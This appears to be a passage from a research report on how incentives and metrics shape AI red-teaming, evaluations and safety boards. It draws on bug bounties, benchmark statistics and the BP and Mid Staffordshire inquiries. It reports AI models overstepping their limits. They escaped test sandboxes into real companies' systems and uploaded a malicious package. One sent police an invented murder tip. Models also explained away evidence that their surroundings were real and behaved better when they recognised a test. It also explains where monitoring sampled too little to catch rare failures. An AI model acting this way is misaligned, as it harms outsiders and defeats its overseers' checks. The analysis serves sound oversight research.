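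The patterns were similar with a more advanced model as attacker and as target. Human attackers might respond differently because they get tired, have specialities and care about money. Feffer and colleagues list incentives among the 13 ways red-teaming exercises vary, but did not test them because their AI attackers received no pay.

### When Google tripled its top reward

Software companies have for years paid outsiders to report security flaws through bug bounty programmes. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards rose most for flaws in systems with worldwide impact, which Google calls Tier 0, and stayed the same for the lowest tier. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, who worked at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Their data covered 957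 separate flaws reported by 487 people. The table's figures for the two tiers are calculated from the paper's published shares.

| Kind of flaw | Per month before | Per month after |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.4 | 48.3 |
| Tier 0, worldwide impact | About 0.3 | About 3.3 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Tier 2, second-lowest | About 10 | About 7 |

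Higher pay led people to report more flaws and changed which flaws they looked for. The number of severe flaws rose by 55 percent, but their share of the total did not clearly change. The larger changes were that people focused more on the best-paid systems and wrote better reports. Existing participants found many of the additional Tier 0 flaws, so they could probably have found them at the old rate. The number of newcomers stayed level, although a few were unusually productive.

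The evidence that the reward caused the increase is strongest for Tier 0 flaws. Their number jumped when the reward changed, while two other Google programmes with unchanged rewards had no significant increase. But the Tier 0 result is based on roughly two dozen flaws, and other events could have contributed. The evidence is weaker for the total. Tests for a sudden jump in July 2024 were inconclusive, and when Wang and colleagues excluded flaws in Google's cloud products, the total no longer rose, although the number of high-value flaws still did.

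Some of the extra effort was probably diverted from Tier 2, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of competing tasks predicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that having fewer medium-value reports could even be an improvement, because each one takes staff time to check. That may be true for Google, but a company that depended on outsiders to find its medium-sized flaws would have to count the missing reports as a drawback.

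### What AI bounties pay for

Google's experience suggests that AI companies could draw skilled people to harder risks by paying much more for reports of them, as long as someone can rank the risks in advance and confirm each report. Security flaws are easier to rank and confirm than deception by a model. An engineer can usually reproduce a flaw and see which systems it affects, but a single deceptive answer may be an accident, and people may disagree about its importance.

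OpenAI announced improvements to its own bounty programme in November 2026. The company now pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and up to $100,000 for exceptional findings (Schock, 2026, *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*). Bonuses for quality, loyalty and special campaigns can raise the maximum to $172,000 (Schock, 2026; Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

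Both companies pay far more for exceptional findings than for ordinary ones, but their other terms differ. Google's 2024 rules base the reward on the system affected and the type of flaw, then adjust it for how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how well the finder described it. OpenAI's temporary campaigns pay more for flaws in new features, which makes sense because nobody has tested those features for long, but this may draw people away from older features that have since changed. OpenAI has also added a five-level loyalty programme. If people reach higher levels by submitting more accepted reports, the programme partly rewards volume and encourages quick, certain findings. This is less of a problem if the levels depend on the value of the reports.

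Bounties also attract false alarms. In 2025, AI writing tools led to a flood of poor reports that sometimes overwhelmed the people checking them. Paying only for confirmed flaws avoids rewarding these reports, but staff still have to read them. Penalizing each wrong report would reduce their number, but it would also discourage people from reporting uncertain findings about unusual risks.

### A wage plus a bonus for measured risk

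*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying red-teamers for the risk they reveal. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In this one, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its safeguards would stop amateurs from using a model to cause large-scale harm.

First, experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person might make. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers past the safeguards, and the developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The developer also records how long each red-teamer needs to fulfil a given number of requests. Finally, it combines these times with experts' estimates of how many people would attempt such harm, how long they would persist and how much damage they would do, to estimate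 the risk that the model adds.

Hired red-teamers would receive a flat wage plus a bonus that increases with the risk their results imply. Members of the public in a bounty programme would be paid only for the requests they fulfilled. Red-teamers could not own shares in the developer or gain substantially from the model's release, because they might then prefer to find nothing. The developer would remove anyone who performed much worse than the others, to stop red-teamers from losing interest.

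The risk measure is better than a plain count of fulfilled requests. Suppose two red-teamers each fulfil 20 requests, one in 10 hours and the other in 200. A count would score them equally. The risk measure gives more weight to the first result, because many more amateurs would spend 10 hours getting past safeguards than would spend 200. The flat wage also provides some income for work that produces no successful attack, which a bounty does not.

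The red-teamers may still choose the easiest requests in the set. Clymer and colleagues allow this deliberately. A real attacker would need particular answers in a particular order, which is harder, so the estimate errs on the side of caution. But the developer may learn little about the difficult requests everyone skipped. As an alternative, Clymer and colleagues suggest scoring red-teamers by the category in which they fulfilled the fewest requests. Someone with 12, 9 and 1 successes in three categories would score 1, and could raise the score only by working on the neglected category.

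Under either rule, red-teamers earn nothing for finding a danger that the experts left out of the set. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply when there are many routes to harm, or when an attacker could do serious damage quickly or with only a few requests. The method also covers only misuse by people. Separate arguments have to address whether the model behaves differently during tests, so a red-teamer who discovered such behaviour might receive no bonus. A separate reward for unexpected errors, which a later section discusses, could help with both gaps.

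Removing the weakest performers also encourages red-teamers to stick with methods that already work, because someone who spends two months on a new approach and finds nothing looks the same as someone who has stopped trying. Yet a careful null result can be informative (see the next section). Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and they did not test the pay scheme.

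A bonus for each dangerous answer also rewards people for attacking the model, not for questioning how the company uses it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object to exercises that aim to collect as many "gotcha" flags as possible. They want red teams to examine the whole process, including the data, the decision to build the system and what happens after release. A red-teamer might discover that nobody reads the monitoring system's alerts at weekends. That could matter more than another harmful answer, but it would not earn the bonus.

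### Where success rates work well

Success rates are most useful when someone else has fixed the attacks in advance. A developer can then test each new version of a model with the same requests, number of tries and judge. The test takes little human labor, since an AI judge can score thousands of responses, and another team can repeat it. Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed 20 percent of the time before a change to the safeguards and 5 percent afterwards. Chance alone would typically move those rates by no more than about 2.5 and 1.4 percentage points, respectively, so the improvement on these attacks is almost certainly real, provided the judge is equally accurate on both versions.

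In a summary of a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, the research centre CSET recommended a similar comparison between versions of a model with and without safeguards. The difference shows how much the safeguards contribute, whereas a low rate for the protected model alone might mean only that the model couldn't do the task. CSET also wanted developers to repeat red-team exercises regularly, because each one tests a model at a single point in time, and to test whole systems as well as individual models.

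A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful over time. If developers train a model to refuse those requests, the attack success rate falls even if slightly different requests still work. Clymer and colleagues try to limit this by not training safeguards on the red team's attacks, except when fixing weaknesses as the developer would after release. A developer can also hide part of the set from the people who build the safeguards, and add new attacks while still reporting results on the old ones separately.

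The success rate on a fixed set of attacks measures the safeguards, but it is a poor measure of the skill of a red team that did not choose the attacks. Red-teamers contribute most by finding kinds of failure the set does not yet include. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this exploratory work from their criticism because a single confirmed example proves that a problem exists, however many tries it took to find.

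## Evaluation teams: benchmarks, thresholds and rare disasters

Inside a developer, the evaluation team is mainly responsible for running fixed tests. It delivers benchmark scores, which are results on a set list of questions or tasks, and judges whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has promised extra safeguards. It also writes up its findings. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on testing, with each new model and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

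Developers rarely disclose how managers judge evaluation teams. A manager can easily check whether a report covers every listed risk, whether it is ready at launch and whether another team can reproduce the scores. A team can do well on all of these and still miss the most dangerous failure. The mathematics of what evaluations can prove is well established, and in 2026 Anthropic described in detail some dangers that its own tests had missed. But nobody seems to have measured how evaluators respond to being judged by such criteria.

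### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails in a share p of trials, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance is 5 percent when np is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

A thousand trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 0.3 percent. A service that handles a million similar requests a day could pass all thousand trials and still fail up to 3,000 times a day. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

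Asking three million short questions is expensive but possible, since an AI judge can score the answers. Long tasks for AI agents are much harder to run in such numbers. In the Anthropic cyber tests described below, the runs that went wrong each took between 10 and 34 hours. Three million ten-hour runs would take 30 million hours, or more than three years with a thousand running at once.

This arithmetic favours testing for common harms. Suppose a team can run 3,000 trials. It could run 300 for each of ten kinds of harm and, if none appeared, report that each occurs less than 1 percent of the time. Or it could use all 3,000 on one kind and show that the rate is below 0.1 percent. A manager who counts the risks covered would score the first plan at ten and the second at one. If one of the ten harms would be a disaster even at a rate of one in a million, the team would learn little about it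 from either plan, but under the first plan the report would show the same clean result for it as for the other nine.

### How far a test can move belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. The "evidential ceiling" of a test is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a model is dangerous, given a fixed testing budget. In Kaur's main example, a dangerous model fails at rate p and an acceptable one at half that rate. A clean result then multiplies the odds of danger by

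[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the test then finds no failures. If a dangerous model fails once in 100 requests, the probability that this model is dangerous falls from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If a dangerous model fails once in 1,000 requests, the probability falls only to about 44 percent, and at once in 10,000 it stays above 49 percent.

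The table gives Kaur's figures for several failure rates. The third column applies to someone who starts from even odds and considers releasing a dangerous model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one.

| Failure rate of a dangerous model | Clean trials needed to halve the odds of danger | Clean trials needed to cut the odds to a hundredth | Chance that a dangerous model passes 520 trials |
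|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 921,028 | 99.5% |

Any limit on the number of trials limits how rare a failure a benchmark can usefully test for. With 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds of danger if the failure rate in question is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because nobody has good figures for how often such failures occur.

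For rare harms, a single failure is much stronger evidence than a clean result. If a dangerous model fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000, one failure in 520 trials doubles the odds that the model being tested is dangerous, while no failures leave them almost unchanged. Kaur finds that above a rate of about 1 in 750, the clean result becomes the stronger evidence. At 1 in 100, a dangerous model should fail about five times in 520 trials and an acceptable one two or three times, so even a single failure suggests that the model is acceptable, though less strongly than no failures would.

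Kaur then compared these requirements with eight public test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 items. Seven of the eight are big enough that a model that fails once in 100 trials would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing them without a failure. To give the same assurance for a model that fails once in 100,000 trials, the largest suite would need about 140 times as many items.

Comparing two models takes even more trials than checking one. If the old version fails on 1 in 100 prompts and the new version fails half as often, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With the eight suites, the chance of detecting it ranges from 15 to 59 percent.

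The review's results are calculated from the size of each suite and from failure rates that Kaur assumed rather than measured. The suites do not all test for the same thing. One measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz. Any plausible change to the assumed rates would alter the exact percentages, but not the conclusion that the suites are suited to common harms and not rare ones.

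### Where the assumptions fail

Kaur's results, like the 3/n rule, assume that the trials are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. Suppose 1,000 prompts come in 40 groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group. Under the standard correction, which Kaur calls an approximation, they count as only about 294 independent prompts, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3 percent to about 1 percent.

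Published reports seldom contain enough detail for this correction. For Claude 2, an old model, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful responses to 4 of the prompts. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, and readers can't calculate it from the report.

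The results also assume a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge that counts borderline answers will record more failures, which can make it feasible to test for a rare harm. For example, a team could count every attempt by a model to leave its test environment, not only successful attacks. But the team would then be measuring a warning sign, which helps only if the sign reliably predicts the disaster.

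The budget of 100,000 trials is also an assumption, and a cautious one for short questions. The boundary depends less on the choice to compare a dangerous model with one that fails half as often. If the acceptable model never failed, the boundary would move from 1 in 72,000 to about 1 in 144,000.

Skilled testers can do far better than a list of prompts. Suppose an expert campaign would break a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign would also break 85 percent of acceptable models, failing to break one cuts the odds by only a third, so Kaur considers the attack success rate a poor guide to a test's value. A hundred approaches by one expert, each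 based on the last, also count as a single trial.

A team can learn how often a campaign would succeed against a dangerous model only by trying it on a model it knows is dangerous. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Even that result would overstate the campaign's success rate if the new model recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

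A larger problem is that test prompts differ from the prompts a model receives in use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. But unless evaluators have reason to think the test resembles the situation where harm would occur, they can't infer a limit on the failure rate there from a test with no failures, however many trials it includes.

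### When a threshold becomes a target

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. They commonly name a few dangers and set a threshold for each, which commits the company before it sees the test results. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company interested only in passing would not have treated an unclear result as a reason for caution.

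Staff also learn from a list of dangers what they can leave for later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) states that Anthropic's framework had so far come into force mainly for serious misuse by people. Bowman and colleagues instead studied harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, and judged the risk of it contributing to a catastrophe very low but not negligible. They did so before the framework required it, which counts against the idea that staff look only at listed risks. But they also described the work as practice for possible future requirements, so the list was influencing their choice of subject even before it changed.

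Anthropic's later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview focused on the risk that a model would use its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering safety research results. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026, models broke into outsiders' systems while trying to complete a test. A team could have assessed the risk in the report thoroughly without asking what a model might do to outsiders while being tested.

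Evaluators can also stop investigating too soon when a model's scores look acceptable. Anthropic's assessment of the incidents, published in September 2026, describes how the company chose between two versions of Claude Mythos 5. Only one had been trained on tasks designed to teach it to accept failure and respect boundaries. The other scored slightly worse on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and the scores were comparable to those of the previous model, Mythos Preview. Employees found the lower-scoring version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company later concluded that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and had probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

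The informal pass mark here was a score roughly as good as the last model's. A drop within normal variation may be chance or may be real, and detecting a real one takes many more trials than most suites contain. Anthropic does not report that anyone's standing depended on the scores, but its account is the clearest available example of a developer accepting a comparable score as sufficient when the difference turned out to matter.

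### What happened outside the tests

Many tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks use a capture-the-flag exercise. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve secret information. Testers switch off the safeguards that normally block such attacks so they can see what the model can do without them.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a test environment run by an outside partner, Irregular, had left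 access open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

A fourth incident came to light in August. Two further disclosures involved tests in which the model was meant to have internet access. In one, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of the UK institute's 43 runs. In the other, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

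| Model and test | What the model did | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Open by mistake |
| Mythos 5, one run | Uploaded a malicious package to the main public source of Python software, from which 15 real systems installed it | Open by mistake |
| Internal research model, one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped on realising that it was real | Open by mistake |
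| Early version of Opus 4.6, one run | Broke into outside systems after trying to abandon a task whose target had gone offline | Open by mistake |
| Mythos 5 at the UK institute, nine runs | Took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations | Deliberate |
| Haiku 4.5 | Sent police an invented witness account of a murder | Deliberate |

The exercises measured whether a model could retrieve the flag but did not record where else it went on the way. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The document does not give the sample size. Sampling is a good way to estimate how a model usually behaves, but it can easily miss a handful of serious exceptions. A random 1 percent of the 141,006 runs would have had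 a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six bad ones, and a random 10 percent would have had a 47 percent chance.

The earliest of the first three incidents dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Once Anthropic searched for such cases, it found all three by the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. The fourth incident, from January, took at least six months to find. Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found while collecting material for a planned investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group.

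Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its own logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). No detective acted on the tip because the email announcing it had gone to spam. The test's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out filling in forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes. Models also filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed, according to press reports cited in Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*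 (2026). Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact.

More trials of the existing tests would probably not have exposed the problem. Anthropic had never run a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. After the incidents, it built one with a simulated internet, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. At that rate, three runs would almost certainly have revealed the behaviour. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did something severely harmful in 31 and 33 percent of runs.

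Anthropic also cautions that these rates come from a scenario run by software that was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and that whenever a model did serious harm, its written reasoning treated some part of the situation as fake, which it was. Even so, the failure seems to have been rare across all of Anthropic's tests but common in one kind of situation that none of them had been designed to cover, and the 3/n rule does not protect against such gaps.

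### Misconfiguration, misjudgement or metrics

No source shows that a performance metric caused these failures. Misconfiguration is the simpler explanation for the first four incidents. In July, when Anthropic knew of only three, it called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment. By September it had revised that view, because the models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. But it still said the configuration error was the immediate cause, and it believed that none of the four would have happened in a properly sealed environment.

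The open connection cannot explain the nine runs at the UK institute, where testers had deliberately provided internet access. Elsewhere, it explains how models reached real systems, but not why nobody noticed for months. Anthropic says one reason is that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. Staff who believe a test is sealed have little reason to check whether a model has left it.

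Overload may have contributed. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. A company short of reviewers for its training environments may well be short of them for its tests too.

In those months, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. These steps do not look like attempts to raise visible scores. By Anthropic's own account, the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

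The metric explanation also does not easily explain the behaviour at the centre of the September assessment. Anthropic calls it biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing. The company had not been tracking it closely. When it later scored its models from 1 to 10, with 1 the best, most of the older ones averaged between 4.5 and 6 and the two newest averaged below 2. The behaviour had improved without close tracking, apparently as a side effect of other changes to training.

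The metric may still explain why staff paid little attention to anything but the flag, since the tests were scored on it. But lack of time or misplaced trust in the sandbox could have had the same effect. As with the SEC's September filings, timing could help separate these explanations. If pressure to finish a report was the cause, staff should have read fewer transcripts per test run in the last weeks before a launch.

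### The case for fixed tests

Benchmarks are still necessary. Fixing a test in advance prevents a developer from waiting to see the results before choosing which behaviour to report. It also allows comparisons between models, as a fixed set of attacks does. Anthropic can show that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behave better than Mythos 5 only because it tested all three in the same scenario. In the choice between the two versions of Mythos 5, the fixed tests gave a weak warning, while people's impressions of how pleasant the model was to use favoured the wrong version.

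Kaur defends benchmarks on similar grounds against critics who consider them close to worthless. If a dangerous model would commit a harm once in 100 trials, 520 trials without a failure support a stronger claim than developers usually make. Kaur does criticize how developers report their results. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

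Developers could add those numbers with no extra effort, and outsiders would then have something to challenge. A reader who knows that a model failed in none of 520 trials, and not just that testers observed no harmful outputs, can calculate that its failure rate on such trials could still be as high as 0.57 percent. The reader can then object that the harm in question would matter even at a rate of one in a million.

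## Safety boards: what the summary figures leave out

A safety board seldom sees test results in full. At OpenAI, company leaders brief the board's safety committee on the evaluations of each major model, according to OpenAI's 2024 description of the committee. A member who hears that a model passed may not learn how many trials it went through or which dangers nobody tested for. Directors are themselves judged on profits, launches, decisions taken and the absence of scandal. Most of the evidence on how this affects what they notice comes from official inquiries into an oil refinery and a hospital. The public record on AI boards covers their powers and a little of how they have used them. Nobody seems to have studied whether the prospect of praise or blame changes these boards' decisions.

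### A "best ever" year at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. Liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it safely. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

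A 2007 report on BP by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, distinguishes personal safety (accidents such as falls) from process safety (fires, explosions and chemical releases). BP mostly measured personal safety. Its main figure was the yearly number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, which counted a death the same as an injury.

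An injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion because explosions are rare. Suppose a refinery has 2,000 workers and 20 recordable injuries a year, a rate of 1 per 100 workers. Preventing ten falls would halve the rate. If decaying equipment raised the yearly chance of a major explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the rate would not change until one happened, and the refinery would have about a 90 percent chance of going five years without one.

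Managers' bonuses at BP's Texas City refinery depended partly on the injury rate. The bonus scheme gave cost measures a weight of 50 percent and safety 10 percent, and in 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure. In July 2004, managers told a visiting senior executive that the rate was the "best ever". The refinery had already had a major fire and a fatal fall that year, and another fatal accident followed in September. BP recorded a rise in leaks and other escapes of material from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, but did not use those figures to manage the refinery.

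The bonus scheme also allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Until 2003, it rewarded staff for completing process safety tasks, such as the repairs that followed an audit. Staff completed 95 percent of these tasks in 2002 and 79 percent in 2004, against a target of 90 percent. The refinery's process safety manager noted that the share had fallen since BP removed the measure from the bonus formula. This is what we would expect if metrics direct attention, but the comparison covers one refinery over two years, and tight budgets were making repairs harder anyway. The completion figures may also be too high, since investigators found that staff often ticked off safety tasks they had not done.

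Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 gave a similar explanation. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophes. The consultants said managers were judged on injuries that happened during their own tenure, while the effects of neglected maintenance might appear during someone else's. Nine plant managers had run the refinery since 1997.

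### What reached BP's directors

A refinery business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". BP's directors were unlikely to read anything so specific. Staff combined the refineries' safety reports, then combined the results again for senior executives and a board committee. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, found that the reports no longer contained figures for individual refineries by the time they reached BP's refining and marketing division.

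An average can hide a bad refinery even when every figure is correct. In the second quarter of 2004, Texas City completed only 63 percent of its process safety tasks. If BP's other four US refineries had each had the same number of tasks and completed 95 percent of them, the average would have been about 89 percent, close to the Texas City target. In its report for 2004, the division claimed "real advancements" in safety and did not mention the refinery's three major accidents or its three deaths that year.

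Poor reporting is only part of the explanation, because senior executives below the board received warnings. They saw a 2002 study that counted more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years and raised concerns about a major accident. In February 2005, refinery managers told two of them about the overdue safety tasks and the workers' concerns. BP's head of safety for refining said that executives had considered intervening further but did not, because the injury rate had improved. This is the most direct evidence that a summary figure delayed action, but it is one executive's account, and it is more comfortable to blame a misleading number than a decision to save money.

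The two investigations disagree about the role of cost-cutting. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that it had damaged process safety. The board reported that BP's refining leaders had asked for a 25 percent budget cut for 2005, and that the refinery's manager got less than half of it reversed. The Baker panel did not find enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety work to cut costs.

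The panel was also milder about the directors. It found that they had monitored process safety using the information management gave them, which included some reports on the condition of BP's plants. But there was a "substantial gulf" between the company's view of its safety systems and how those systems performed. No director had a background in refinery operations or process safety, and someone who did might have asked why a report on safety contained so little about explosions. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint a director with that background.

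Government inspectors had relied on the same kind of figure. OSHA concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates, which reduced its attention to rare disasters. A refinery that lowered its injury rate could therefore reassure its directors and become a lower priority for inspectors, even if its risk of an explosion had not fallen.

### The targets at Mid Staffordshire

The most alarming figures at BP did not reach the directors in a usable form. A worrying figure was available at an English hospital in the same years, but the people in charge did not treat it as a reason to act.

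Between 2005 and 2008, patients at the main hospital in Stafford suffered appalling care. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), chaired by Robert Francis, mainly blamed the board of the public trust that ran the hospital. The board had not listened enough to patients and staff, and it had not made sure that managers corrected known faults. Francis attributed this partly to the board's focus on meeting national targets for access to care, balancing the budget and becoming a foundation trust, a status that brings more independence from the government.

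The board succeeded when judged by its targets, finances and status. The trust won foundation status during the period of poor care, after the health department and a national regulator had examined it. Another regulator found it largely compliant with the standards of the time.

The trust's death rates were evidence against this favourable picture. The health secretary told Parliament in 2010 that they had been significantly above average since 2003. The trust's leaders looked for an explanation in how staff had coded patients' records. This was reasonable to check, because hospitals use those records to adjust death rates for how ill their patients are, but it was no substitute for checking the wards. Francis described a culture that gave more weight to good news than to signs of a problem. The death rates eventually helped to reveal the truth, but it came out mainly because a determined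 group of patients and relatives kept complaining.

The inquiry provides strong evidence that the board failed, but weaker evidence that targets caused the failure. Other English hospitals had similar targets and did not fail as badly, and Francis also blamed tolerance of poor standards, bad communication between agencies and repeated reorganisation. The targets better explain why the failure lasted so long, since meeting them gave the board and its regulators reason to think the hospital was doing well.

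Other hospital boards have misjudged their hospitals' performance. In 2010, the health researchers Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein published a survey of chairs of non-profit hospital boards in the United States. Fewer than half named quality of care as one of their board's two top priorities. At hospitals with low quality scores, 58 percent of chairs thought their hospital was better than typical, and none thought it was worse.

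Boards of high-scoring hospitals paid more attention to quality. Perhaps attentive boards improve hospitals, or perhaps well-run hospitals attract attentive directors. The scores mainly recorded whether patients received recommended treatments, so the survey does not establish that attentive boards save lives. It suggests that many directors did not know how their hospitals compared with others, although the information existed.

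### Facebook's 97 percent

A summary figure can also mislead by leaving out the total that matters. In 2021, Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its own systems had found more than 97 percent before any user complained. In internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee, staff estimated that automated systems were removing posts responsible for only 3 to 5 percent of views of hate speech. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the estimate that October.

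Both figures can be correct. Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts and the company removes 4,000, of which its systems found 3,880 and users reported 120. The systems found 97 percent of the removed posts, but 96 percent of the hateful posts are still online. If users then lose patience and their reports lead to only 40 removals, the systems' share rises to 99 percent even though the company removes fewer posts. The 97 percent figure is a share of removed posts, but a director who wants to know how much hate speech remains needs the number of all hateful posts.

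Facebook objected that the low estimate ignored other measures, such as showing a post to fewer people. It considered prevalence, the share of all views that were views of hate speech, a better metric. It estimated prevalence at about 5 views in every 10,000, down by almost half in nine months. Prevalence does have the advantage of including views of hateful posts that nobody removed. But it depends on reviewers recognising hate speech in a sample, and a low average can hide much higher levels in one country or language.

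An AI developer could confuse its board in the same way by reporting that automated monitors had caught 97 percent of confirmed incidents. The directors would still need to know how many incidents nobody had confirmed.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has given a safety board unusually direct power over launches for an AI company. Its Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the non-profit that oversees the company, can require extra safeguards and halt a model's release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, led its four members in late 2025. In an interview published in Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's concerns went well beyond threats to humanity's survival, ranging from help with weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health.

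Kolter testified in a court case that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more information had held up models on many other occasions. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's recent restructuring, welcomed this testimony but pointed out that the public does not know when or why the committee intervened.

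Two formal delays are hard to interpret without the number of releases the committee reviewed. Two out of five would suggest a demanding committee, and two out of fifty a lenient one, unless nearly all the models were ready for release. If outsiders praised the committee for delays, it would have a reason to make formal requests where a quiet question would do, whereas praise for smooth launches would give it a reason to avoid them.

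OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, which raises a more serious question about what the committee knew. The models were still in testing, so a committee briefed only before launches would have heard about them too late. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test but said there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and cyber tests resumed three days later. The coalition does not know whether anyone told the committee about these events before the attack.

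The committee's formal role covers model development as well as releases, so it could have asked about them. It is less clear whether it had the time, since its members are part-time and the coalition found no public evidence that the non-profit employed anyone specifically to help them oversee the company. A staff shortage could explain a missed warning even if no metric was distorted. OpenAI has since announced that the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the incident.

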